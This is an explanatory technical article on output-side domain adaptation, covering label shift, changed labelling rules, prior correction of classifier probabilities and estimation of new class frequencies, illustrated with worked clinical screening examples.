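# Output-side domain adaptation: label shift, changed labelling rules and how models are adapted to them

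## What can change on the output side of a model

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with models trained on one body of data, the source domain, and then used on another with different statistics, the target domain. For example, a hospital may train a diagnostic model on last summer's patients and run it on this winter's. In *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, Kouw and Loog (2018) define a domain as a space of possible inputs, a space of possible outputs and a probability distribution over input-output pairs. In domain adaptation, as they define it, the two spaces stay the same and only the distribution changes.

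Output-side adaptation deals with changes in the outputs that belong to a model's inputs. Some classes may have become more common, or people may now apply a different rule to decide which output is correct. Much of the work on domain adaptation instead concerns inputs that look different, such as scans from a new machine.

A modern classifier has two parts. Its earlier layers turn an input x, such as an X-ray, into a list of numbers called the representation, Φ(x). The output layer, w, turns that list into a prediction, usually a probability for each class. The whole model is w(Φ(x)), in the notation of *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a paper on prediction rules that stay valid across several data sources. An engineer can often adjust only w, or the probabilities it produces, without the data and computing needed to retrain Φ.

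### Three kinds of shift

Let p(x, y) be the distribution of input–output pairs in the source domain and q(x, y) the distribution in the target domain. Any such joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

In the first split, p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is how probable each output is for a given input. In the second, p(y) is the label distribution, or how common each correct output is, and p(x|y) is how inputs are distributed within each class. In each of the three standard kinds of shift, one factor changes while the other factor in the same split stays fixed.

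Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. Kouw and Loog give the example of a pollster who wants to know whether people find their city overpopulated but asks only people on the main square. The sample then contains too many people from the crowded centre, although residents of any given district answer as they would in a citywide poll.

Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a model trained in August on chest X-rays from patients, 0.1% of whom had pneumonia. In January the model predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. If an outbreak is the reason, pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, and only its frequency has changed.

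Posterior drift is a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same. The same inputs arrive in the same proportions, but their correct outputs differ. In Kouw and Loog's example, a model uses a flu patient's age, general health and other details to predict whether the patient will recover or suffer complications. If doctors later count more conditions as complications, patients can change class even though their records stay the same. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, add cases where label quality differs. Crowd workers and experts may label the same images with different accuracy, and errors in storage or transmission may corrupt some of the data.

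The names vary between literatures. Label shift is also called prior shift, target shift or prior probability shift, and posterior drift is also called concept shift. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) use prevalence shift and annotation shift for roughly the same two things.

### Two senses of "output-side"

Label shift and posterior drift are both output-side changes, but they affect the inputs differently. An invented example is a small clinic whose model has one input, whether the patient coughs. At this clinic, 90% of pneumonia patients cough, 10% of all other patients do, and 1% of patients have pneumonia. So 10.8% of all patients cough, and 8.3% of those who cough have pneumonia.

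Now an outbreak raises the share of patients with pneumonia to 10%, while the disease causes coughing as often as before. This is label shift. The share of patients who cough rises to 18%, because patients with pneumonia cough more often than the rest and there are now more of them. The probability of pneumonia given a cough also rises, from 8.3% to 50%. Label shift therefore starts on the output side but usually changes the mix of inputs too, so someone who looks only at the inputs will usually notice a change.

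In the stricter sense of the term, the inputs do not change. Suppose that there is no outbreak and 10.8% of patients cough, as before, but the clinic starts to file bronchitis under the same heading as pneumonia. Now 30% of coughing patients carry the label, and nothing changes for the others. Inspecting the inputs would not reveal this change. The share of all patients who carry the label also rises, from 1% to about 3.3%, so a change in how common a label is does not by itself prove label shift.

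The two cases also differ in how much must be relearned. Under label shift with k classes, the whole change in p(y|x) follows from the k new class frequencies, of which only k − 1 are free because they sum to one. Practitioners usually express these as class weights, the ratios q(y)/p(y). In the outbreak, the weights are 10 for pneumonia and about 0.91 for its absence, and these two numbers are enough to correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. Under posterior drift, the correct output may change differently for different inputs, so there may be no short description of the change unless it follows some simple pattern.

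Both kinds of change can ruin a model's calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cases it gives a probability of 0.7 are positive. A clinic model that gives every coughing patient an 8.3% probability of being ill is perfectly calibrated before the outbreak, but that figure is far too low during the outbreak, when half of those patients are ill. The model still ranks patients correctly, because coughing patients remain more likely to be ill than the others, so a check of ranking alone would miss the error.

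The output layer receives the representation Φ(x), not the input x. Label shift in x is also label shift in Φ(x). Lipton and colleagues prove that if p(x|y) is stable, so is the distribution of the model's predictions within each class, and the same reasoning applies to any fixed function of the input, including Φ(x). Posterior drift that leaves the distribution of x unchanged also leaves the distribution of Φ(x) unchanged.

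Covariate shift in the inputs can still require a change to the output layer if the representation omits information that affects the label. For example, a representation that ignores age gives the same vector to a young and an old patient with the same cough. If the clinic starts seeing older patients, and older patients with a cough more often have pneumonia, the correct probability of pneumonia for that vector rises, even though the correct probability for each individual patient has not changed.

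### Which way the causes run

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, argue that the causal structure of a task gives a reason to prefer one split of p(x, y) over the other, although the algebra does not. They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. Under this assumption, if the frequency of the causes changes, there is no reason to expect the mechanism to change with it.

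In causal prediction, as Schölkopf and colleagues call it, the input causes the output. The mechanism is p(y|x), and a change in p(x), the distribution of causes, should leave it unchanged, which is covariate shift. In anticausal prediction the output causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. The mechanism is then p(x|y), and a change in how common the disease is should not change the distribution of symptoms within each patient group, which is label shift. Here p(y|x) is only a by-product of p(y) and p(x|y), so it changes whenever either of them does.

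Schölkopf and colleagues say that they prove no theorems, and their evidence is indirect. Their assumption implies that unlabelled inputs should help a model in anticausal tasks and be useless in causal ones, because p(x) carries information about p(y|x) only in anticausal tasks. To test this, they took data sets from an earlier regression study and sorted them by causal direction. Unlabelled inputs had reduced the error on all seven data sets that they judged anticausal (p = 0.0156, the lowest value that a two-sided signed-rank test can give with seven data sets). On the nine causal ones there was usually little improvement (p = 0.65). The samples are small, and the sorting relied on the researchers' own judgement. The experiment also concerns the independence assumption in general and does not directly test whether p(x|y) stays the same when p(y) changes.

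To decide whether a task is causal or anticausal, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. For photographs of skin lesions, the answer depends on where the label came from. Editing the photograph would not change a biopsy result, so predicting that result is anticausal. A dermatologist's visual judgement of the lesion as "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" could change with the edit, so predicting that judgement is causal. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the scan.

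The causal direction in handwritten digit recognition is disputed. Schölkopf and colleagues regard the task as anticausal because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. *Invariant Risk Minimization* closes with a dialogue between two fictional graduate students, one of whom takes the opposite view. He argues that human annotators produce most labels in supervised learning by looking at the pixels, so the image causes the label. If annotators are consistent and work the same way everywhere, p(y|x) should be stable. The other student agrees about human annotations but still considers the problem anticausal when the label has another origin, such as a biopsy paired with an X-ray.

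The disagreement is largely about whether y is the digit the writer intended or the digit a reader sees. This makes little practical difference for legible digits, because the two are the same. If every image unambiguously belongs to one class, a change in how often people write 7s fits the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. The distinction matters for scrawls that could be a 1 or a 7. If y is the intended digit, the guess should take into account how often people write each one.

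A single data set may also mix the two directions. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, asked whether the text of a review leads its writer to a star rating or the rating comes first and the text justifies it. They compared each rating with the average sentiment of all the review's sentences and with the average sentiment of only its most intense and last sentences. They took a closer match with the second average as a sign that the rating came first. By this measure, the text came first in 56% of some 35,000 Yelp reviews and the rating in 44%. These percentages are rough at best, because the measure is a proxy from psychology and nobody asked the reviewers which came first. If the mixture is real, neither p(x|y) nor p(y|x) is the stable mechanism for the whole data set.

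Posterior drift fits most naturally into causal tasks, where the mechanism is the act of labelling. That mechanism may change when a hospital adopts another grading scale or when trainees take over from senior radiologists. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, counts changed diagnostic criteria among such shifts, which it rates the most difficult kind because the predictive mechanism itself has changed. In an anticausal task with a fixed definition of the label, strict posterior drift would be something of a coincidence, because the changes in p(y), p(x|y) or both would have to leave p(x) exactly the same. This would happen, for example, if two equally common classes swapped their appearance.

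### What data from the target domain can reveal

A team that has just deployed a model often has only unlabelled inputs from the target domain, because labels are expensive. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, notes that without assumptions about the shift, such inputs permit no meaningful prediction of the target labels or their distribution. Suppose the clinic's staff know only that the share of coughing patients has risen from 10.8% to 18%. If they assume label shift, 10% of patients must now have pneumonia. If they assume covariate shift (perhaps because more of the patients smoke), each coughing patient still has an 8.3% chance of pneumonia, and about 1.6% of all patients have it. The two estimates differ sixfold solely because of the assumption.

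Lipton and colleagues set out three conditions under which unlabelled inputs can identify the new label distribution. The first is label shift itself, an unchanged p(x|y). The second is that every class present in the target domain also occurs in the source domain. The third is that the model's confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class receives each predicted class, is invertible. This means that no class's pattern of predictions is a weighted combination of the other classes' patterns. A rule that predicts pneumonia whenever a patient coughs meets this condition if 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones cough. If both groups coughed equally often, their patterns would be the same, and the share of coughing patients would carry no information about the share of ill ones. The model need not be accurate or calibrated for the method to work.

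Under posterior drift with p(x) unchanged, unlabelled target inputs carry no information about the new labelling rule. They have the same distribution as the source inputs, so any statistic computed from them differs from its source value only by sampling noise. However many are collected, they are compatible with any new rule, including one that reverses every label. Kouw and Loog conclude that adaptation in this setting is impossible without labelled target data, because estimating p(y|x) requires observing x and y together.

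Schölkopf and colleagues describe an exception to this for numerical outputs. If the output equals a fixed function of the input plus independent noise, and only the noise has changed, then unpaired outputs (target outputs without their inputs) are enough. For label shift, by contrast, unpaired outputs give the new class frequencies directly, and a published survey of how common a disease is can provide the same information.

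| Data from the target domain | Covariate shift | Label shift | Posterior drift, inputs unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled inputs | The new input distribution | The new label distribution, under the three conditions above | Nothing |
| Unpaired outputs | At most a sign that something has changed | The new label distribution, directly | The new rule, only under strong assumptions |
| Labelled pairs | The new input distribution, and a check that the rule has held | The new label distribution, and a check that each class looks the same | The new rule, as precisely as the number of pairs allows |

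Each column of the table assumes that the team already knows which kind of shift it faces and that only one has occurred. In practice, shifts can combine, as when an outbreak coincides with a new referral policy that sends older patients to the clinic. Tasche analyses a family of combinations in which a label shift follows a covariate shift or the other way round. He points out that, without further constraints, the target inputs alone do not determine which combination took place. A team with only unlabelled inputs therefore has to use other information, such as how the patients came to the clinic and who assigned the labels, or get some cases labelled.

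## Correcting predictions when the label distribution is known

If a team knows that it faces label shift and knows the new label distribution, it can correct the model's probabilities with a few multiplications. The new distribution can come from a survey or from one of the estimation methods in the next section.

### The formula

Bayes' rule expresses the appearance of each class in terms of the class probabilities, in the source domain and in the target domain:

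p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y)

q(x|y) = q(y|x) q(x) / q(y)

Under label shift the left-hand sides are equal. Equating the right-hand sides and solving for q(y|x) gives

q(y|x) = [p(x) / q(x)] · [q(y) / p(y)] · p(y|x)

The factor p(x)/q(x) is the same for every class. Nobody has to know it, because the probabilities for one input must sum to one, and dividing by their total removes it. So q(y|x) is proportional to p(y|x) q(y)/p(y). With the class weights w(y) = q(y)/p(y), the full formula is

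q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / Σⱼ w(j) p(j|x)

This method, called prior correction, takes a simple form in a neural network. The network usually computes a score for each class, the logit, and turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. A logit is therefore the logarithm of the class's probability plus a term that all classes share, so multiplying the probability by w(y) amounts to adding log w(y) to the logit. Because log w(y) depends on the class but not on the input, an engineer can build it into the output layer once without changing the representation.

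Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the two-class version as a theorem about how a probability should change when the base rate changes. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derived the formula for any number of classes by the steps above, and already called it "well-known". Lipton and colleagues credit both Elkan and a 1995 work by Bishop for the case of known base rates. Elkan stressed that his theorem is about true probabilities, regardless of how a model estimates them. The correction is exact when the model's probabilities and the class weights are exact, and errors in either carry over into the result.

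### A worked example

Suppose a screening test flags 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of healthy ones (its specificity). Its developers trained and checked it on patients of whom 10% were ill. A clinic then uses it on a population in which 1% are ill, and the disease looks the same in both groups.

Of 10,000 source patients, 1,000 are ill. The test raises an alarm for 900 of them and for 450 of the 9,000 healthy patients, so 900 of the 1,350 alarms are true, or 66.7%. A calibrated model gives this probability of illness after an alarm. Of 10,000 target patients, only 100 are ill. The test raises an alarm for 90 of them and for 495 of the 9,900 healthy patients, so 90 of the 585 alarms are true, or 15.4%.

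Prior correction arrives at the same figure without any target patients to count. The class weights are 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 for illness and 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 for health, and the corrected probability after an alarm is

(0.1 × 0.667) / (0.1 × 0.667 + 1.1 × 0.333) = 0.154

For every patient, the correction adds log 0.1 = −2.30 to the logit for "ill" and log 1.1 = 0.10 to the logit for "healthy". After a negative test, the same weights lower the probability of illness from 1.16% to 0.11%. The corrected probability is accurate only if the prevalence figure is accurate. If 2% of the target patients were ill, the right probability after an alarm would be 27%.

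| Measure | 10% of patients ill | 1% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Ranking quality (AUC) | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Precision (share of alarms that are true) | 66.7% | 15.4% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.95% |
| Accuracy of calling everyone healthy | 90% | 99% |

### Which performance measures change

Sensitivity is calculated only from ill patients and specificity only from healthy ones. Label shift changes the sizes of these two groups but not the mix of cases within them, so both measures stay the same. The AUC, a standard measure of ranking quality, also stays the same. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half, and this does not depend on the group sizes.

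With only two classes, prior correction also leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, because it multiplies everyone's odds of illness by the same factor, here 1/11. With three or more classes, it can change which of two patients is ranked as more likely to have a given disease, because the patients may have different competing diagnoses, which the correction weights differently.

Precision depends on both groups, and it falls sharply in the example because healthy patients now far outnumber ill ones. Calibration fails too, as it did for the cough model during the outbreak. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, demonstrated this with simulated data in which two classes are equally common in the source domain but class 1 makes up 80% of the target domain. They used the mathematically optimal source classifier,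 which is calibrated by construction. Among target cases that it gave probabilities near 0.5, class 1 was clearly more common. The formula corrects a probability of exactly 0.5 to 0.8.

Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the sizes of the two groups. In the example, sensitivity and specificity are close, so the shift barely changes accuracy. A clinic that monitored only accuracy would see a slight improvement while 85% of its alarms were false. However, accuracy can fall sharply if the shift favours classes that the model handles badly. *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2020) reports that a standard image classifier had an average error of about 24% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but up to about 80% on some classes.

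The best threshold for acting on the model's raw output moves as well. Elkan shows that when correct decisions cost nothing, the right policy is to treat a patient whose probability of illness is at least

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is 20%. The uncorrected 66.7% lies above it and the corrected 15.4% below it, so the correction changes the decision from acting to not acting. Among 10,000 target patients, acting on every alarm gives a total loss of 535 units (495 for false alarms and 40 for the ten missed cases), while ignoring the test gives 400, so the corrected decision is the right one. If a missed case is ten times as bad, the threshold drops to 9.1%, and acting on alarms gives the smaller loss (595 units against 1,000).

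With two classes, a team can get the same decisions by moving the threshold instead of correcting the probabilities, as *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes. A threshold of 20% on the corrected probability corresponds to 73.3% on the uncorrected one. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold on the corrected probability is 50%, and no patient in the example reaches it. The most accurate policy is then to call everyone healthy, which is right for 99% of patients but misses all the ill ones.

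Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data with two classes. They trained a small neural network on equal shares of both classes and tested it on sets in which one class made up between 10% and 90% of the examples. Averaged over ten runs, correcting with the true class shares raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0% when that class made up 10% of the test set, and from 88.5% to 92.0% when it made up 90%. Between 40% and 60%, the gain was at most 0.2 points. The gain grew with the size of the shift, as the formula implies, but the data were generated to satisfy the label shift assumption.

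### Why the correction is wrong under covariate shift

Under covariate shift p(y|x) stays the same, so a model with the correct p(y|x) needs no correction, however much the share of ill patients changes. An example in which prevalence falls to 1% needs another feature besides the test result, because with the figures above and an unchanged p(y|x), 1.16% of patients would be ill even if there were no alarms. Suppose the model also uses age, and prevalence has fallen to 1% because the clinic now sees mostly children, who hardly ever get this disease. If the model correctly gave an adult with an alarm a 66.7% probability of illness, that probability is still correct, and prior correction would wrongly lower it to 15.4%.

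The team therefore has to find out why prevalence fell before correcting anything. Under covariate shift, adaptation may also help a model with an incorrect p(y|x), but the weights are then the ratios q(x)/p(x). Podkopaev and Ramdas expect these to be harder to estimate than class weights, because the input usually has many dimensions.

### Retraining with weighted examples

A team can also use the class weights during training. Lipton and colleagues retrain the model to minimise a weighted sum of its losses on the source examples,

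Σᵢ w(yᵢ) ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ) measures how badly the model predicts example i. On average, the weighted loss over source examples equals the ordinary loss over target examples. In the screening example, each ill patient counts as 0.1 of a patient and each healthy one as 1.1. The 900 true alarms then count as 90 and the 450 false ones as 495, exactly the numbers in the target population, and the retrained model gives 15.4% directly.

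With enough data and a flexible enough model, retraining and rescaling should give the same probabilities. Retraining has an advantage when the model is too simple to fit the data, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Such a model must make errors somewhere, and the weights move them to cases that are rare in the target domain. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, retraining means training the model again for each new target domain, while rescaling only needs new weights.

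Elkan recommended in 2001 that practitioners train on the data as they are and account for base rates and costs afterwards. He had analysed Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so changing the class proportions in the training data changes only its estimated base rates. He argued that the proportions have little influence on how a decision tree grows, though they strongly affect how it is later pruned.

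Importance weighting also calls for caution with large neural networks, because its effect can fade during training. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the researchers could not distinguish the results of most weightings from those of unweighted training. They took a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting, and on average 82% of the differently weighted models then agreed on a given test image. Among runs that differed only in their random starting point, 78% agreed.

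This probably happens because a large network can classify every training example correctly. After that, training can keep reducing the loss by making the network more confident, and most of the remaining loss comes from the examples closest to the boundary between the classes. For linear models on separable data, earlier work had proved that the boundary converges to the position farthest from the nearest examples, which depends on where the examples lie and not on how much each one is weighted. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of the fading effect along these lines.

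Class weights still had little effect when Byrd and Lipton repeated the experiment with 5% of the training labels flipped, which makes the correct label uncertain. They ran this test because cats and dogs are easy to tell apart, which could by itself explain why the weights hardly mattered. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples of one class from the training data did change the predictions, so the researchers suggest this kind of sub-sampling as an alternative to weighting when data are plentiful.

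How much this matters in practice depends on the length of training. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas practitioners usually stop after three or four. Lipton and colleagues had earlier reported gains from weighted retraining after ten passes, at which point, according to the later findings, the weights could still have an effect. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also describes theory in which weights still matter when training stops after a finite number of steps. The strength of the correction therefore depends on when training stops and how strongly the model is regularised, which is awkward because neither is related to the target population.

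*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) compared rescaling with weighted retraining on handwritten digits, small photographs and images of diabetic eye disease. Rescaling did better than two retraining methods, as long as the researchers calibrated the model first. The methods also estimated q(y) differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rescaling rather than retraining.

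### The need for calibrated probabilities

Any error in the source probabilities carries over when they are rescaled, and rescaling can magnify it. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove a bound for a model that sorts its predictions into bins and gives each bin one set of class probabilities. If the class weights are exact, the total error in a bin's target probabilities is at most 2κ times the error in its source probabilities, where κ is the largest class weight divided by the smallest non-zero one. In the screening example κ is 11, so the bound allows up to a 22-fold increase.

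Actual errors may grow much less, or even shrink. They grow most when a rare class becomes more common. Suppose the clinic moves from 1% prevalence back to 10%, and the model gives patients without an alarm a 1.1% probability of illness when the correct figure is 0.1%. After correction they get 11% instead of 1.2%, so the error grows from one percentage point to almost ten.

Modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated. A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a single number, but Alexandari and colleagues found that this can leave systematic errors in how often the model predicts each class. They got better results by also adding a constant to each class's logit, fitted on held-out source data. They also estimated p(y) by averaging the model's calibrated predictions on those data instead of counting labels. The two estimates should agree, but if they do not, dividing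 by the estimate from label counts leaves part of the model's bias in the result.

A team must also correct only once. If it retrains the screening model with class weights and also rescales the outputs, the probability after an alarm falls from the correct 15.4% to 1.6%. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports a double correction of this kind on an image data set whose most common class has 100 times as many examples as its rarest. Accuracy was 45.8% with balanced resampling of the training data, 47.2% with an adjustment to the logits, and 45.0% with both. The combination did best on the rare classes, but its accuracy on the common ones was 48.7%, compared with 62.4% for the logit adjustment alone.

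### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

A model can also return a set of labels, such as {ill, healthy} when the evidence is unclear. Conformal prediction builds such sets to contain the correct label with a chosen probability, called the coverage, such as 90%. It uses labelled examples held out from training. Each example gets a score, which is higher the lower the model ranks the correct label. The method then finds a cut-off that about 90% of the scores do not exceed. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is within the cut-off. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the new cases must come from the same distribution as the held-out examples.

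Label shift can break this guarantee. For instance, a set that always contains only "healthy" has 90% coverage when 10% of patients are ill, but only 70% when 30% are. Podkopaev and Ramdas repair the method with the class weights. To decide whether label y belongs in the set, they give held-out example i, with label Yᵢ, a share of

w(Yᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(Yⱼ) + w(y))

in the calculation of the cut-off. The rest goes to the new case, which they treat as if it had the highest possible score. They prove that the sets reach the chosen coverage if the weights are exact. With estimated weights, they prove this only in the limit of ever larger samples and under some further conditions.

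In a simulation, the shares of three classes changed from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. Unweighted prediction sets fell short of the chosen coverage, while weighted sets reached it. On a data set of wine ratings, sets built with the true weights came close to the target coverage, and those built with estimated weights did slightly worse.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also discuss an older method that needs no weights. It computes a separate cut-off for each class from held-out examples of that class. If the prediction sets contain the correct label for at least 90% of ill patients and at least 90% of healthy ones, they contain it for at least 90% of all patients at any prevalence. The method therefore works even when q(y) is unknown. But the sets tend to be larger when the classes are hard to tell apart, and with many classes there may be too few held-out examples for each cut-off.

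High coverage does not imply high precision. In the screening example, returning {ill} after an alarm and {healthy} otherwise gives 90% coverage among ill patients and 95% among healthy ones, but at 1% prevalence, 85% of the {ill} sets are wrong. A doctor deciding what to do after an alarm needs the corrected probability.

### Logit adjustment for rare classes

Many data sets contain a few common classes and a long tail of rare ones. A model can score well on such data even if it does badly on the rare classes, so researchers often measure the balanced error, the average of the per-class error rates. This equals the ordinary error in an imaginary target domain where all k classes are equally common. Prior correction for this domain sets q(y) = 1/k, which means subtracting log p(y) from each logit, as *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives. The remaining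 term, log(1/k), is the same for every class, so it doesn't change the prediction.

*Long-tail learning via logit adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) proposes two ways to adjust a classifier's logits for balanced classes. One subtracts τ log p(y) from the logits of a trained model, where τ sets the strength of the adjustment and τ = 1 gives exact prior correction. The other builds the adjustment into the training loss, so that the network learns logits that already suit balanced classes. Menon and colleagues report that both were effective on four real-world long-tailed data sets.

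Adjusting a finished model takes less computation than retraining it, but leaves its representation unchanged. Success then depends on the quality and calibration of the existing logits, as *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) points out. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) says in its review of the field that such methods may perform worse than those that address the imbalance throughout training.

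The same formula corrects predictions from models trained on artificially balanced data. Saerens and colleagues give the example of a case-control study, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease. A screening model trained on such data would give a 94.7% probability of illness after an alarm. If 1% of the target population is ill, the class weights are 0.02 for ill and 1.98 for healthy, and the corrected probability is again 15.4%.

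Conversely, adjusting a model towards balanced classes makes its probabilities wrong for a population in which some classes really are rare, and it will predict those classes too often. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) found this pattern in models that identify cell types from gene activity. Averaged over nine settings, logit adjustment found more of the rare cells than standard training did, but it had the lowest precision on them of the six training losses compared. Giving examples of rare classes more weight in the loss still helped in these experiments, raising precision by 3.1 percentage points and sensitivity by 5.4.

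Other recent work questions whether the class frequencies in the training data are the right numbers to subtract. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the class distribution implied by a model's own predictions can differ from those frequencies, and corrects for the implied distribution instead. Adding this correction to existing methods raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points in all twelve comparisons on two large long-tailed image collections. *Neural Prior Estimation* (2026) learns a correction that varies with the representation of each input.

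*Beyond Logit Adjustment* (2026) proves that a constant for each class is sometimes not enough. If two inputs need incompatible corrections for the same pair of classes, no fixed constants can rank the pair correctly for both. The derivation from Bayes' rule remains valid, but it assumes correct source probabilities, and a real model's errors can differ from input to input. These errors are likely to be worst for classes with few training examples. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) adds that the assumption of an unchanged p(x|y) is also doubtful for such classes, because a handful of training images may not represent the variety of images the model meets later.

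## Estimating the new label distribution from unlabelled inputs

Prior correction needs the class weights, and a clinic without a survey of its patients has to estimate them from unlabelled cases. Counting the model's predictions gives the wrong answer. In the screening example, the test flags 90% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones. If 1% of the clinic's patients are ill, the test flags 5.85% of all patients, nearly six times the true prevalence.

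Two main methods do better. One infers the label distribution from the model's predictions, using error rates that the developers measured on source data. The other searches for the label distribution that makes the observed target inputs most probable.

### Inverting the confusion matrix

Let ŷ be the class that a model predicts for an input. Under label shift, the model's error rates within each class do not change, because

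p(ŷ|y) = Σₓ p(ŷ|x) p(x|y)

The model alone determines p(ŷ|x), so this factor stays the same as long as nobody retrains the model. Label shift by definition leaves p(x|y) unchanged. A team can therefore measure p(ŷ|y) on labelled source data and use it in the target domain, where the share of cases with prediction ŷ is

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) q(y)

Running the model on unlabelled target inputs gives the left-hand side, so only q(y) is unknown. For the screening test at an unknown prevalence π, the equation for alarms is

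0.0585 = 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π)

and its solution is π = (0.0585 − 0.05)/0.85 = 1%.

Lipton and colleagues turned this calculation into a general method for classifiers, called Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE). After submitting their paper, they learned that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of it in 1966, in work on screening tests.

With k classes there are k equations for k unknowns. BBSE uses a confusion matrix C whose entry in row i and column j is the share of all source cases that belong to class j and receive prediction i. If μ lists the share of each prediction in the target domain and w lists the class weights, then

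C w = μ, and so w = C⁻¹ μ

For the screening test, with 10% of source patients ill, the two equations are

0.090 w(ill) + 0.045 w(healthy) = 0.0585

0.010 w(ill) + 0.855 w(healthy) = 0.9415

The solution is w(ill) = 0.1 and w(healthy) = 1.1, the same weights as in the previous section.

A team splits its labelled source data in two. It trains the model on one half and estimates the confusion matrix from the other, because a model usually makes fewer errors on its training examples than on new ones. The team then counts how often the model predicts each label on the target inputs and solves the equations. If the team already has a model trained on older data, it can skip the split and use all the labelled source data for the matrix.

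These equations depend on all three conditions for identifying the label distribution. Under label shift, the team can reuse the source error rates. The weights are all finite because every target class also occurs in the source domain, and only one set of weights fits the predictions because the matrix is invertible. The team can check invertibility on source data, but can't tell from the matrix whether the error rates still hold in the target domain.

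If a class is so rare that the model never predicts it, the confusion matrix has a row of zeros and can't be inverted. Lipton and colleagues suggest a "soft" version of BBSE for such cases. It replaces the counts of predicted classes with the average probability the model gives each class, which can still be informative about a class the model never predicts. Otherwise, the team can merge classes that the model confuses and estimate their combined share.

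### How large the error can be

Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here ŵ is the estimate, n is the number of labelled source examples, m is the number of target inputs, c is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. The value of σ measures how well the model separates the classes, because it is the smallest change in the predictions that a one-unit change in the weights can cause. If the model cannot tell two classes apart at all, σ is zero and the bound is infinite.

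For a perfect classifier, σ equals the share of the rarest class in the source data. In the screening example this would be 0.1, close to the actual test's 0.089. With k equally common classes, σ cannot exceed 1/k, so the factor 1/σ² is at least 100 for ten classes and at least 10,000 for a hundred.

The first term in the brackets comes from errors in the confusion matrix. It grows with the weights, which are large for classes that were rare in the source domain and are common in the target domain. Lipton and colleagues therefore advise teams that can choose their training examples to collect equal numbers from each class. The second term comes from random variation in the target predictions. Both terms are roughly inversely proportional to the sample size.

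The bound shows what the error depends on, but its constants are too large for planning sample sizes. The proof requires n > 80 log(n)/σ², or about 117,000 source patients in the screening example. Far fewer patients are enough for a usable estimate. If the test's error rates are known exactly, 1,000 target patients give an alarm rate with a standard error of 0.74 percentage points. Dividing by 0.85 gives a standard error of 0.87 points for the prevalence.

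Errors in the matrix can matter just as much. Suppose the developers measured a specificity of 95%, but the true figure is 94%. At 1% prevalence, the test raises an alarm for 6.84% of patients. The equation then gives a prevalence of 2.2%, and adding more target patients would not correct this error.

### Nearly singular matrices

Even with a good test, random variation can make the estimated prevalence negative. In the screening example, this happens when fewer than 5% of patients trigger an alarm, as they do in about 11% of samples of 1,000 patients. BBSE then sets the negative weight to zero, because retraining with a negative weight would reward the model for its errors.

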